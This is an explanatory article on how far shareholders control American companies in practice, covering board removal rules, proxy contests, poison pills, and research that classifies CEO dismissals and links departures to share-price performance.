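# CEO turnover, takeovers and shareholder activism as evidence of effective owner control

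## How shareholders can remove or redirect managers

A public company's shares trade on a stock exchange, so thousands of people and funds may own it at once. Very few of them help run it, which is the job of salaried managers under a chief executive. Economists call the owners principals and the managers agents, who act on the owners' behalf with some freedom. This arrangement raises large sums for large undertakings. But managers can expand the company for their own power or prestige, overpay themselves, turn away a good takeover offer or stay too long, and the owners bear most of the loss.

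In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means drew wide attention to the weakness of shareholder voting, writing that directors of American companies could use its machinery "to become a self-perpetuating body" (quoted in the Cato Institute's *The Mythical Benefits of Shareholder Control*). Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence on whether they were right. These studies cover how often boards dismiss chief executives and whether dismissals follow bad results, how often buyers attempt takeovers over managers' objections, and what unhappy investors get when they campaign or vote in protest. This evidence bears on effective control, meaning owners' ability to remove or redirect a manager in practice, whatever their legal rights.

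### From shareholder to board to chief executive

Shareholders elect a board of directors, most of whom work part time, and the board hires the chief executive, sets the pay, monitors the results and dismisses the executive if necessary. Corporate law in the United States comes from the states, and Delaware's matters most because so many large companies are incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause.

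Shareholders depend heavily on their power to remove directors because their other powers are limited. Only the board can initiate a merger or a change to the company's charter, and courts decline to judge whether directors' business decisions were wise. Bebchuk (2007) notes in *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise* that judges have defended this restraint on the ground that dissatisfied shareholders can always vote the directors out.

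Shareholders often cannot remove or redirect managers quickly. Delaware allows a company to have a staggered board, in which directors are divided into as many as three classes and only one class is up for election each year. If a board has nine members in three equal classes, a challenger who wins every available seat one year holds only three and must win again the next year to have a majority. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove the other six directors in the meantime only for cause. An article in the trade publication Deal Lawyers describes the Delaware courts' threshold for cause as so high that a would-be acquirer cannot realistically count on meeting it. Most American public companies had staggered boards when Bebchuk wrote. Karpoff and Wittry (2022), in *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, report that large companies have since been giving them up, while small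 ones have been adopting them.

### Why owners may do nothing

Bebchuk gives the example of a $200 million company whose directors are doing a poor job, and an investor with 3% of the shares who is considering nominating rivals. The campaign would cost the investor $0.5 million, and the incumbents would spend $2 million of the company's money, 1% of its value, on keeping their seats. The challenger has an even chance of winning. A win would raise the value of the shares by 5%, and even a loss would raise it by 2% by pushing the board to improve. After subtracting the incumbents' spending, the gain is 4% if the challenger wins and 1% if the challenger loses, an average of 2.5%, or $5 million.

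Shareholders as a group should want this contest. But the investor's share of the gain is only $150,000, while the expected cost is $250,000, because the investor can reclaim expenses from the company only by winning. The investor therefore does not start the contest. On these figures, only a shareholder with more than 5% of the shares would go ahead. The others wait for somebody else to act and hope to share the benefit, which economists call a free-rider problem.

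Ownership is less scattered than it was in 1932. *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (Gilson and Gordon, 2016) describes how retirement saving and low-fee diversified funds have concentrated American shares in the hands of institutions. *The Agency Problems of Institutional Investors* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst, 2017) starts from the same concentration. Larger shareholders have more reason to act, but only up to a point, because a fund manager is itself an agent. It invests other people's savings for a small fee and keeps only a small fraction of any value it adds to a company.

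Heath, Macciocchi and Ringgenberg (2025), in *The Economics of Investor Engagement*, found that between 2019 and 2023 eleven large fund managers held talks with 3% of the companies in which they held stakes worth $10 million or less, and with 86% of those in which their stakes were worth $10 billion or more. They conclude that fund managers engage with companies less than would be best for shareholders as a whole. They infer this from a model of the managers' choices, since nobody can observe the ideal amount of engagement.

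### The routes, from mildest to most forceful

Most pressure starts in private. An investor's staff telephone, write to or meet the company's executives and explain what the investor wants. The average fund manager in Heath and colleagues' data did this with 318 companies a year, about 12% of its portfolio, at a cost of roughly $8,000–10,000 each time. These talks leave almost no public record, and Heath and colleagues could study them only because many fund managers now publish stewardship reports, which are annual accounts of their dealings with companies. Without such reports, outsiders learn little unless an investor chooses to speak up, as McCahery (2015) observes in *Corporate Governance Preferences of Institutional Investors*.

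Large shareholders also have a legal reason to be tactful with managers. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a company's shares must report the holding to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors who do not aim to influence control of the company may use a simpler form, Schedule 13G. Under guidance that SEC staff issued in February 2025, these investors can usually tell management their views and how those views may affect their votes, but they may lose the right to use the simpler form if they press management to adopt specific measures. Freedman, Mantel and Astore (2026), three lawyers at a New York firm, write in *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage* that this guidance discouraged such conversations. In September 2026 the staff loosened the position somewhat, saying that a meeting the company requests does not, on its own, disqualify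 an investor from using the form.

Shareholders can protest by withholding support from a director who stands unopposed, or by voting against the executives' pay in a say-on-pay vote, which is advisory in the United States. This takes little effort beyond deciding how to vote, and the result is public. The company must report the votes for, against and withheld on Form 8-K, the form for significant events, within four business days of the meeting's end, as SEC staff guidance explains. Few other ways of influencing managers leave such a complete record. But under the default rule that Bebchuk describes, an unopposed candidate wins with a single vote in favor, though some companies have adopted stricter rules.

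An activist investor, often a hedge fund, goes further by buying a minority stake and pressing for changes such as a new strategy, the sale of a division or a different chief executive. The activist pays for the stake and the campaign, while other shareholders get most of any gain. This is still far cheaper than buying the company, and Karpoff and Wittry cite research that attributes the growth of hedge-fund activism to this lower cost. An investor that passes 5% and wants to influence control must file the fuller Schedule 13D within five business days of the trade. Investors below 5% don't have to file one, so researchers may never hear of a quiet campaign. The board can end a campaign by settling with the activist, usually by giving it some board seats.

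If the company refuses, the activist can start a proxy contest, an election in which a shareholder puts up rival candidates for the board. A proxy is the form by which absent shareholders authorize someone to vote for them. A company that handles shareholder mailings reported that contests in 2003–2005 cost challengers $368,000 on average, but thought the true figure was higher. The challenger in a fight over the amusement-park operator Six Flags spent far more, about $4.8 million on bankers, lawyers, travel and vote-gathering, and another $5.5 million as a signing bonus for an experienced executive who joined its list of candidates. It won three seats. Incumbents spend the company's money whether they win or lose. Each side files its campaign documents with the SEC, so proxy contests are easy to count.

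Only the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and they don't need a shareholder vote. The company pays for the search for a successor and any severance the contract promises, and the directors face some awkward months. The company again reports the change on Form 8-K, and the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* gives the deadline for most such reports as four business days. The filing gives the date the executive left but may not show whether the executive chose to leave, so a forced exit can look much like a retirement.

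### Hostile takeovers and the poison pill

A hostile takeover is an attempt to buy control of a company against the wishes of its board. The bidder usually appeals directly to shareholders with a tender offer, a public offer to buy their shares at a stated price, which federal law requires it to keep open for at least 20 days. This is by far the most expensive route, because the bidder pays for most or all of the company, normally above the market price, and often for a lawsuit as well. Armour and Skeel, in *The Divergence of U.S. and UK Takeover Regulation* (2007), found litigation in about a third of hostile bids for American companies between 1990 and 2005. But a buyer of the whole company keeps all the gains from any later improvement, so a bid can make sense even when a 3% shareholder would gain too little to act. Hostile bids are easy to identify from filings and press reports. Fear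 of a bid may also lead managers to run the company better, but no filing records that effect.

Boards have a powerful defense against takeovers called a poison pill. If a buyer's stake passes a set level, usually 10–15%, the pill gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares at a discount. In the version Armour and Skeel describe, those shareholders get two shares for the price of one.

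Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder buys 15 of them, enough to trigger the poison pill. For each of the other 85 shares, the holder pays $10 and receives two new shares. The company issues 170 shares and takes in $850, so it is now worth $1,850, or about $6.85 for each of its 270 shares. The bidder's stake falls from 15% of the votes to 5.6%, and its value falls from $150 to about $103, with the $47 difference going to the other shareholders.

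No bidder wants to trigger a poison pill, so it has to persuade the board to cancel the pill or, failing that, win a proxy contest and install directors who will. If the board is also staggered, the bidder has to win two contests at least a year apart. Armour and Skeel conclude that managers with both defenses have almost complete discretion to resist a bid. In Britain, by contrast, managers may not act to frustrate a bid without the shareholders' consent.

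Karpoff and Wittry think American takeover defenses raise a bidder's costs but seldom defeat the bid. Their example is Twitter, whose board adopted a poison pill against Elon Musk in April 2022 and agreed to sell to him ten days later. One case cannot settle the point, since a board may adopt a pill to gain time for bargaining while intending to sell all along. Counting the companies that have pills does not help much either, because nearly every American board can adopt one at any time without asking the shareholders.

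### Right, rate and ability

Challengers rarely win control of larger companies through proxy contests, although in 2003 the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz told the SEC that such a contest was already "a viable alternative and a viable threat". Bebchuk found 303 contested appeals for shareholders' votes between 1996 and 2005, but most concerned a merger, a sale of the company, an investment fund's structure or some other matter. In 118 cases, rivals wanted to take over the board and run the company differently. They won 45 of these contests, about half of them at companies worth less than $50 million. Only 24 of the 118 companies were worth more than $200 million, and challengers won at eight of those.

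Shareholders plainly had the legal right to replace directors, but the intervention rate, meaning the share of companies or managers that owners act against in a given period, was tiny. The low rate does not refute Wachtell's claim, which was about ability, because a threat can be real even if nobody carries it out. Bebchuk considered whether shareholders were simply content, but found that hard to believe when hundreds of companies had recently had to correct their published earnings. His argument is reasonable about the obstacles to a contest. It is weaker as a measure of owners' power, because his count of victories leaves out boards that gave way in private, chief executives whom directors dismissed under pressure, and contests that served a takeover.

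Starting an intervention is also easier than making it succeed. A challenger who wins the first election at a company with a staggered board can still be outvoted for the next year. Shareholders can pass a resolution by a majority and see the board ignore it, as Bebchuk says a large number of boards have done. A director can lose the support of most voters and keep the seat. A count of shareholder actions would include all of these cases, even though the owners have not yet redirected the managers in any of them.

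Anyone can look up shareholders' legal rights in a statute or charter and count their interventions from public filings, but researchers have to infer effective control from dismissals, bids, campaigns and votes. A low rate of these events may mean that owners are powerless, or that managers behave well because they expect to lose their jobs otherwise. Researchers therefore need to know which of these observations can distinguish the two situations.

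## Records of chief executive departures and how they are classified

Companies do not have to reveal why a chief executive really left. Larcker, Tayan and Watts, in *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), studied 1,399 departures from American public companies between 2017 and 2021. Companies most often said that the executive had "retired", followed by "resigned" and "stepped down". Any of these could describe a free choice or a firing, and only words such as "terminated" or "removed" clearly indicated a dismissal. Researchers therefore have to rely on circumstantial evidence to decide which departures to count as dismissals, or "forced turnover".

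The company and the departing chief executive usually both have reasons to be discreet about a dismissal. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on companies that describe a firing as voluntary so that the executive can keep a retirement and severance package. A company may also worry that a dismissal would free the executive to join a competitor. Directors have reputations to protect as well. *CEO turnover and director reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2025) found that outside directors linked to a forced departure faced many more withheld votes when they stood for re-election.

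Protecting the share price is another motive for disguising a forced exit. *CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions* (2019) reports that companies investors know little about try to present forced exits as voluntary, and that the market then reacts less negatively. A study like this can only include the disguised exits that researchers were able to detect.

### The Parrino procedure

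Most researchers use some version of a procedure from Parrino (1997), in *CEO turnover and outside succession*. Parrino relied on announcements in the Wall Street Journal, followed by a wider search of the business press. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, apply the procedure in three steps:

1. If the press reports that the board fired the chief executive, or that the executive left under pressure or over policy differences, the departure counts as forced.
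2. Among the remaining executives, those under 60 get a closer look. A departure provisionally counts as forced if the company gives a reason other than retirement, death, poor health or another job. It also counts as forced if the executive is retiring but announced it less than six months ahead.
3. The researchers then search the press again for these provisional cases. They change a case to voluntary if the reports convincingly give personal or business reasons unrelated to the company, or if the executive stays on as chairman of the board.

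All other departures count as voluntary. The second step is based on the assumption that healthy people in their fifties seldom leave such a job without another lined up, and that people who plan to retire usually say so well in advance.

*State of research*, from the trade publisher exechange, lists several well-known weaknesses of the procedure. The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach think the departures it marks as forced probably were forced, but that it misses executives whom the board pressed to resign without the press finding out. This makes the measured dismissal rate too low. Errors around the age limit can lower or raise the rate. A 61-year-old whom the board quietly pushes out counts as a voluntary departure, which lowers it, while a 58-year-old who wanted to leave, and did so quickly without saying much, counts as a forced one, which raises it.

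Fee and colleagues, whom exechange also quotes, point out that newspapers rarely report an outright firing, so most classifications depend on the executive's age. They also suspect that reporters are more likely to call a departure forced when the company is doing badly. This may be the more serious problem for studies of owner control, because it would make dismissals look more closely tied to poor results than they are.

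Jenter and Lewellen counted 879 forced and 2,395 voluntary departures for 1993–2010, so about 27% were forced. Most earlier studies had put the share at 13–21%. Almost none of the departures counted as forced involved executives aged 60 or over, but executives of that age also left more often when their companies had performed badly. It is hard to believe that boards dismissed almost nobody in this age group, though some of these executives may have chosen to go.

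The age limit also distorts comparisons between new and long-serving executives. The estimated annual rate of forced turnover falls from 4.6% in an executive's second year to 1.0% after 17 years or more. Earlier researchers took this decline as a sign that managers become entrenched, and so harder to remove, the longer they stay. Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of the decline to long-serving executives being older.

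### An open database

For years each research team made its own list of dismissals, and outsiders could seldom check it. Gentry and colleagues set out to build a public list. They started with Execucomp, a commercial database of executives at companies in the S&P 1500 share index, and ran an automated news search that returned 28,424 articles. Paid online workers judged 5,242 of these relevant to a chief executive's departure. Students, and later an outside firm, read the articles along with company filings and sorted 4,141 departures between 2000 and 2018 into eight categories.

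| Category | Departures |
|---|---|
| Died in office | 48 |
| Left because of illness | 69 |
| Dismissed for job performance | 870 |
| Dismissed for personal conduct | 153 |
| Retired | 2,193 |
| Left for a new opportunity | 117 |
| Other, such as interim executives and exits after a merger | 649 |
| Too little information | 42 |

Boards dismissed 1,023 of the 3,450 chief executives outside the last two rows, or 30%. Excluding dismissals for personal conduct lowers the figure to 25%, so this choice of definition changes the rate by more than four percentage points. Excluding exits after mergers also matters, because some of those executives presumably lost their jobs when a new owner took over.

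The scheme has no age limit, and an executive who stays for a handover can still count as dismissed. Coders considered whether the press coverage was critical or more like a farewell tribute. They assumed that a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence against it, which again lowers the measured dismissal rate, since a well-hidden dismissal is counted as a retirement.

An independent coder reviewed 200 of the departures and agreed with the original coding 87% of the time. That is good for this kind of task, though two people who read the same misleading article will tend to make the same mistake. Each entry includes a short account of the departure and links to the sources, so anyone who disagrees can recode it. A newer version has appeared since the October 2024 one, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023*.

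### How far lists of dismissals agree

Three other research teams gave Gentry and colleagues the lists behind their published papers, on condition of anonymity. The lists classified similar shares of departures as dismissals (23%, 28% and 30%), but they often disagreed about which executives had been dismissed. The correlations between the lists ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. If two lists each marked 25 of the same 100 departures as dismissals, a correlation of 0.43 would mean they had only about 14 of those dismissals in common.

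Some disagreements came from plain mistakes. One team recorded a dismissal at the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices, but the interim chief executive had returned to his old post as finance chief and resigned from it some months later. Other disagreements arose because the teams had different rules about misconduct, or because a team assumed that anyone over 64 must have retired.

Another common assumption was that a board would never let a dismissed chief executive stay on as a director. Ray Irani of Occidental Petroleum was 75 when he stepped down as chief executive in 2011 and became executive chairman, so one list recorded his departure as a voluntary retirement. But large investors had been demanding change, and the board had announced his exit in response. Gentry and colleagues consider it a negotiated ouster, which Irani could soften because he had run the company for 20 years and owned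 a lot of its shares. He later failed to win enough votes to remain a director. A study of owner control that relied on this list would miss a case in which shareholders got the change they demanded.

Gentry and colleagues then fitted the same statistical model to all four lists. In each one, dismissals were more common after poor share returns, but the size of the effect varied. Moving from the 75th to the 25th percentile of returns raised the probability of dismissal by 52% in their own data and by 68% in one of the others. A single downgrade of the company's shares by a stock analyst raised it by 7–11% in three lists and made no apparent difference in the fourth. A chief executive who also chaired the board was 35% less likely to be dismissed in one list and 57% less likely in another. Some of this variation arises because the lists cover different companies and years, not only because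 they classify departures differently. The link with share returns looks solid, but a precise estimate of its strength from any one list may be unreliable.

The researchers expected that removing dismissals for personal conduct would strengthen the link between dismissals and performance, but the link weakened slightly, possibly because boards are more forgiving of misconduct when business is good. Best Buy's chief executive, for example, left in 2012 for breaking the company's rules on personal conduct, but sales had also been falling for months.

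### Dismissals that public sources miss

*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses the full minutes of board meetings, which outsiders almost never see, from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year at each company. Four of the companies replaced their chief executive that year or were in the process of doing so. In at least two of these cases the board had forced the executive out, and nobody could have known this from public information.

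One of these executives was young and good at launching projects and finding money for them, but bad at daily operations and at relations with employees. The operating figures got so poor that the executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed that they needed someone else, and several told the executive so. The executive found a good job at another company, and the public announcement mentioned only the new position and the firm's gratitude. The Parrino procedure classifies this departure as voluntary, because even a young executive is not counted as forced out if they leave for another job.

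Four departures are far too few to estimate how many dismissals researchers miss, as Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge. Government ministers appointed these directors, so the boards may have behaved differently from boards that shareholders elect. Still, a private company could easily have made the same announcement.

Some researchers use scores that allow for doubt about whether a departure was forced. The Push-out Score, which the financial journalist Daniel Schauber developed for exechange, runs from 0, for no sign that the board forced the executive out, to 10, for an evident dismissal. It takes account of the executive's age, notice and tenure, the share price, the stated reason, the successor and the wording of the announcement. In the case of Laxman Narasimhan, who left Starbucks in 2024, exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* lists among the warning signs that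 he was 57, had been in the job for 17 months and left abruptly without an explicit reason. The share price had fallen by more than 20% during his tenure, and two activist investors had been putting pressure on the company.

Of the departures that Larcker and colleagues studied, 29% had high scores and 23% had low ones, according to *Reading between the lines when CEOs abruptly step down* in Becker's Hospital Review. Almost half fell in between, so the measured dismissal rate depends heavily on the cutoff a researcher chooses. Shareholders had lost 42% over the three years before the high-scoring departures and gained about 8% before the low-scoring ones, according to the same article.

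A poor share price raises the score, so some of that gap results from how the score is calculated. Larcker and colleagues removed the share price from the score and still found a strong association with returns. But exechange also considers the company's business performance and whether it released bad news on the same day, so the adjusted score probably still depends partly on performance. An executive who leaves a struggling company voluntarily may get too high a score, which would raise the estimated dismissal rate.

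### One departure under several schemes

Suppose a 61-year-old chief executive announces her retirement with three months' notice. She has been in the job for eight years, and the share price has fallen by a third. She also gives up her board seat. The company has no permanent successor ready, and no newspaper reports that the board wanted her to leave.

Under the Parrino procedure, her departure counts as voluntary. At 61 she is too old for the second step, so her short notice and the share price make no difference. Had she been 59, her departure would provisionally have counted as forced, because she gave less than six months' notice. A variant by Johan Maharjan, which exechange describes, requires only two months' notice, so under that rule her departure would have counted as voluntary even at 59.

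Other researchers count an executive as dismissed if she leaves before 65 and gives up her board seat. This rule catches some quiet firings, but it can overstate the dismissal rate because it also counts people who retire a little early and choose to leave the board too. Gentry and colleagues would classify the same departure by its press coverage. They would record a dismissal if reporters blamed her for the company's results, and a retirement if reporters wrote favorably or said little.

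exechange considers it highly likely that an executive was pushed out if at least six of nine signs are present. She shows two of them for certain, the poor share price and the missing successor. That is not enough for a confident verdict of dismissal, but it hardly proves that she wanted to go.

Language models could read the coverage much faster than students, and they already copy figures such as pay ratios out of company filings about as accurately as people do. But no accuracy figure for classifying chief executives' departures seems to have appeared by late 2026, and this task is harder because the filing often doesn't show whether the executive was forced out. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) finds that different models give different scores to the same earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. Judging the tone of departure announcements could well produce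 similar disagreements. Even a model that matched human coders perfectly would miss the dismissals that they miss. Jenter and Lewellen avoid the need to classify departures by estimating how many would not have happened if the company had done well, whoever made the decision.

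## Regressions linking poor performance to departure

If owners can remove managers who do badly, chief executives should leave more often after bad results than after good ones. Economists call the size of this gap turnover-performance sensitivity. To estimate it, they record whether each chief executive left in each year, along with the company's recent share returns or profits, its size, and the executive's age and time in the job. They then use a regression to estimate how the chance of departure changes with performance, holding the other characteristics constant. Most researchers use a logit or probit model, both of which keep predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

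Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, studied 60,816 company-years at American companies between 1991 and 2007. They left out executives who died, fell ill, lost their posts in an acquisition or moved straight to an executive job elsewhere, and counted the remaining departures in three ways. The table shows the worst and best fifths of companies, ranked by share returns relative to their industry.

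| Departures counted | All companies, per year | Worst fifth | Best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.2% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| With a severance or consulting payment (S&P 1500 companies only) | 4.8% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| With press reports of a forced exit | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Each count of departures is clearly linked to performance, and Fee and colleagues found a link in every model they tried. It was stronger for share returns than for profits. Its apparent size depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. Executives in the worst-performing fifth were 3.6 times as likely as those in the best to leave amid reports of a forced exit, but only 1.9 times as likely to leave at all. The gap between the two groups, however, was 7.8 percentage points for all departures and 1.3 for reported forced exits, so the link with all departures covers many more people.

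Earlier studies mostly looked at forced turnover and found that poor performance had modest effects. According to Jenter and Lewellen's summary of these studies, the yearly probability that a chief executive was forced out was only 2 to 6 percentage points higher in the worst-performing tenth of companies than in the best-performing tenth.

In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990), Jensen and Murphy concluded that the threat of dismissal gave chief executives little incentive to perform well. They estimated that an executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. Shareholdings contributed far more to this figure than dismissal did. In a companion article, *CEO Incentives* (1990), they called for a greater threat of dismissal for poor performance. Other economists took the low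 rate of dismissals as a sign that managers were entrenched.

### Departures that good results would have prevented

Jenter and Lewellen argue that these studies missed many departures that bad results had caused. They call a departure performance-induced if it would not have happened had the company done well. In their model, a chief executive faces two separate risks of leaving each year. One depends on performance, x, and the other, which covers things like ordinary retirement, does not. The total probability of leaving is:

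P(x) = P_other + P_induced(x) − P_other × P_induced(x)

The last term avoids counting the same person twice, such as a 65-year-old who was about to retire and whom the board would have dismissed anyway. Researchers cannot observe P_other directly. Jenter and Lewellen assume that departures at the best-performing companies have nothing to do with performance, so the rate at those companies, P(top), can take its place. Rearranging the equation gives:

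P_induced(x) = (P(x) − P(top)) / (1 − P(top))

Suppose 8% of chief executives leave the best-performing companies each year and 20% leave the worst. Of 100 executives at the worst companies, 8 would have left anyway. Poor performance explains the departure of another 12, about 13% of the 92 who would otherwise have stayed.

Jenter and Lewellen applied this method to 2,727 departures between 1993 and 2011, measuring performance by share returns relative to the industry over about three years. The departure rate rose from 7.7% a year in the best tenth of companies to 18.7% in the worst. Across all companies, performance-induced departures averaged 4.4% a year out of a total of 11.7%, or 38% of all departures.

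The assumption about the best companies is probably too strict, because some executives who left companies in the top tenth might have stayed if results had been better still. Jenter and Lewellen therefore also fitted a model that estimates both risks together and lets the performance-induced risk fall smoothly toward zero as performance improves. It estimated a performance-induced rate of 2.1% even at the 95th percentile of performance and raised the overall performance-induced share to 55%. In simulated data, this second model recovered the true rates almost exactly, while the first model's estimates were slightly too low. This is a useful check, but the simulated departures followed the second model's own equations, and real ones may not.

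The assumption would also fail if other companies hired away successful executives. Such moves would raise the departure rate at the best-performing companies and make the estimate of performance-induced turnover too low. Jenter and Lewellen cite evidence that these moves are rare. They also point out that the departure rate differs by only 0.6 percentage points between the two best-performing tenths of companies, compared with 3.3 points between the two worst. This suggests that most departures at the best-performing companies are unrelated to performance.

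However, the comparison with the very best companies sets a high standard. A 64-year-old who retires from an average company, but would have stayed if it had been booming, counts as a performance-induced departure. On the first method's figures, about a fifth of all such departures come from the better-performing half of companies. The 38–55% range is therefore not an estimate of how many departing executives had failed.

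The strongest evidence that earlier studies missed some performance-induced departures is the pattern in those the Parrino procedure classifies as voluntary. Their yearly rate rises from 6.8% in the top 5% of companies by performance to 13.7% in the bottom 5%. The rate would be unlikely to double if these were all ordinary retirements. In the second model, 41% of the "voluntary" departures were more likely than not to be performance-induced, as were 82% of the forced ones.

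Measuring performance-induced turnover instead of forced turnover changes which executives appear hard to remove. Forced turnover drops steeply the longer an executive stays, partly because the procedure for classifying departures as forced has an age limit. Performance-induced turnover falls by only about a quarter, from 7.0% in the second year to 5.3% from year 17 on. Founders also have a lower forced turnover rate than other chief executives (2.5% against 3.1%), but their performance-induced rate is, if anything, higher (7.9% against 6.9%).

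In a summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Jenter and Lewellen conclude that entrenchment is limited because boards are willing to replace even founders and long-serving executives who perform badly. The figures show that such executives leave after bad results, but they don't establish that boards forced them out, since a wealthy founder may have chosen to leave.

Performance-induced departures are also more common when shareholders show signs of being unhappy. In the year an activist reported a stake above 5% and the year after, the rate of these departures was 11.9%, compared with an estimated 6.3% for the same companies without the activist. When institutional investors' combined stake fell by at least ten percentage points in a year, the rate in that year and the next was 10.1%. Neither event was associated with a significant rise in departures unrelated to performance. Shareholder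 pressure may make boards less patient with poor results, but activists may also pick companies whose boards are already losing patience.

### Dismissal for an industry's bad luck

Suppose an oil company's shares fall by 40% in a year when those of similar companies fall by 30%. If its shares normally move in line with the industry's, only the other 10 points are evidence about its chief executive. Jenter and Kanaan (2006) formalized this reasoning in an early version of their work. A shock that hits every company in an industry is no evidence about any one executive's ability, so a board that judges ability correctly should dismiss no more executives in a slump than in a boom.

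Boards seemed to dismiss CEOs partly because of poor industry performance. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, collected 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures from 1993 to 2009. They split each company's returns into a part predicted by its industry's returns and a company-specific remainder, then used both parts to predict forced turnover. A fall in the industry part from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of a forced departure.

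Boards made some allowance for bad luck. In most of the checks in Jenter and Kanaan's *Internet Appendix* (2014), a fall in share price that came from the industry had between half and four-fifths as much effect on CEO departure as an equal fall specific to the company. If boards had made full allowance, the industry's part would have had no effect.

An industry slump added little to the risk of losing their jobs for CEOs who were outperforming their industry. It mainly endangered those who were underperforming, who were much safer when the whole industry was booming. Jenter and Kanaan suggest that a CEO who is ahead can defend himself by pointing to rivals who are doing worse. One who is behind lacks this defense in a slump, but in a boom the industry's good results can make his poor performance less obvious.

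Boards may have mistaken bad luck for bad management, but there are other explanations. In an industry with few competitors, a chief executive's decisions may affect every company's results, so an industry slump could be partly that executive's fault. But the effect remained among companies with less than 1% of their industry's market value, which are too small to move the industry. Some executives may also deserve blame for taking their companies into the wrong industry. The 2006 version tested this by comparing companies with their competitors from several years earlier, and the effect again remained.

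Slumps may also reveal more about an executive's ability or call for different skills, which is harder to rule out. The 2006 version found some evidence that boards pay closer attention to a company's own performance when its industry is doing badly, though not in every test. If boards were learning more in slumps, one might expect the industry effect to be largest for new executives, whom they know least, but the appendix shows no sign of this. Share prices reacted about equally to dismissals in good and bad times for the industry, so investors did not seem to regard dismissals in slumps as worse decisions.

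### The challenge to the industry effect

Fee and colleagues doubted that the effect existed. They combined their three ways of counting departures with three ways of measuring share returns: raw percentages, logarithms and rank order. Poor industry returns predicted more departures in only one of the nine combinations, which paired press-reported forced exits with raw returns and was the closest to Jenter and Kanaan's approach. Even there, the effect disappeared when Fee and colleagues switched to a simple linear regression.

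A few extreme years may have a large influence on estimates that use raw returns, because a share can gain several hundred percent but can lose only 100%. To see how much this mattered, Fee and colleagues simulated departures that depended on a company's own performance, measured in logarithms, and not on its industry's. They then ran a logit model with raw returns on 1,000 such simulations. For the broadest count of departures, they found an industry effect in 26% of the runs, at a threshold that should produce a false alarm in only 5%. False alarms were even more common for press-reported forced exits.

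Most of the checks in Jenter and Kanaan's appendix do not resolve this objection, because they vary how the industry part of performance is separated from the company's own but keep the press-based classification and a type of model that Fee and colleagues found to behave almost exactly like a logit. One check uses profits instead of share returns and still finds an industry effect, but Fee and colleagues found no convincing effect of industry profits in their own data.

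Fee and colleagues make a strong case that industry performance has little or no effect on CEO departures overall, because their estimate of the effect is precise and close to zero. Their case is weaker for openly forced exits. In the sample they built to resemble Jenter and Kanaan's, the estimate from the logarithmic version has such a wide margin of error that it is compatible with no industry effect, but also with one almost as strong as the effect of the company's own performance. It remains uncertain whether boards openly dismiss CEOs for their industry's bad luck.

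Fee and colleagues found one exception that passed their tests. During the financial crisis, chief executives of financial companies left more often when their industry did badly. These companies may have needed a different kind of leader, or governments that had bailed them out may have pressed for changes. If governments were responsible, the departures would be weak evidence of shareholder power.

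If Jenter and Kanaan are right about open dismissals, owners and their boards can remove managers but do not reliably distinguish bad management from a bad year. Suppose two chief executives each trail their industry by ten points, one in a boom and one in a slump. The board has the same power in both cases, but it dismisses the second executive because of the slump and keeps the first because rising share prices make the results look acceptable.

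In a slump, the dismissal rate would rise partly because share prices had fallen everywhere, so an observer who counts dismissals might mistake the rise for greater vigilance by owners. Luck also weakens the threat of dismissal as an incentive, since an executive who works hard can still lose the job in a bad year for the industry. Researchers can reduce the measurement problem by adjusting for industry returns, but they then leave out any dismissals that the industry's bad luck caused. Jenter and Kanaan therefore recommend including both industry and firm-specific performance in the regression.

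### Who decided, and whether the right people left

A regression can show that departures follow poor results, but not whether the board or the chief executive made the decision. Jenter and Lewellen consider this secondary, because a company benefits when an unsuitable chief executive leaves, whoever decides it. That is reasonable in a study of company performance, but the distinction matters a great deal when judging whether owners have effective control, because an executive may resign after two bad years under a board that would never have acted.

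Fee and colleagues found that only 5.5% of executives who left before 60 took one of the top four jobs at another company in the sample within four years. Executives whom the press had not reported as forced out did no better in finding such jobs than those it had reported as forced out. Across both groups, the median executive who found one moved to a position with expected pay about a quarter lower. At S&P 1500 companies, departures with a severance or consulting payment were about three times as common as exits the press reported as forced.

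From this, Fee and colleagues infer that most departures are involuntary, except among people near retirement age. They recommend treating a departure as involuntary unless there is strong evidence otherwise, whereas most earlier researchers did the reverse. The poor job prospects make it unlikely that many of these executives left for something better. But some may have wanted to stop working, and a board can pay departing executives out of gratitude as well as to get rid of them.

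It is even harder to tell whether the right people left. Share returns are an imperfect guide to ability, and boards know things that outsiders don't. In the appendix's figures, 132 of the 791 dismissed executives had done better over the previous year than their industry's returns would predict. Some of these dismissals may have been mistakes, and others may have followed misconduct or a dispute over strategy that the share price did not reflect.

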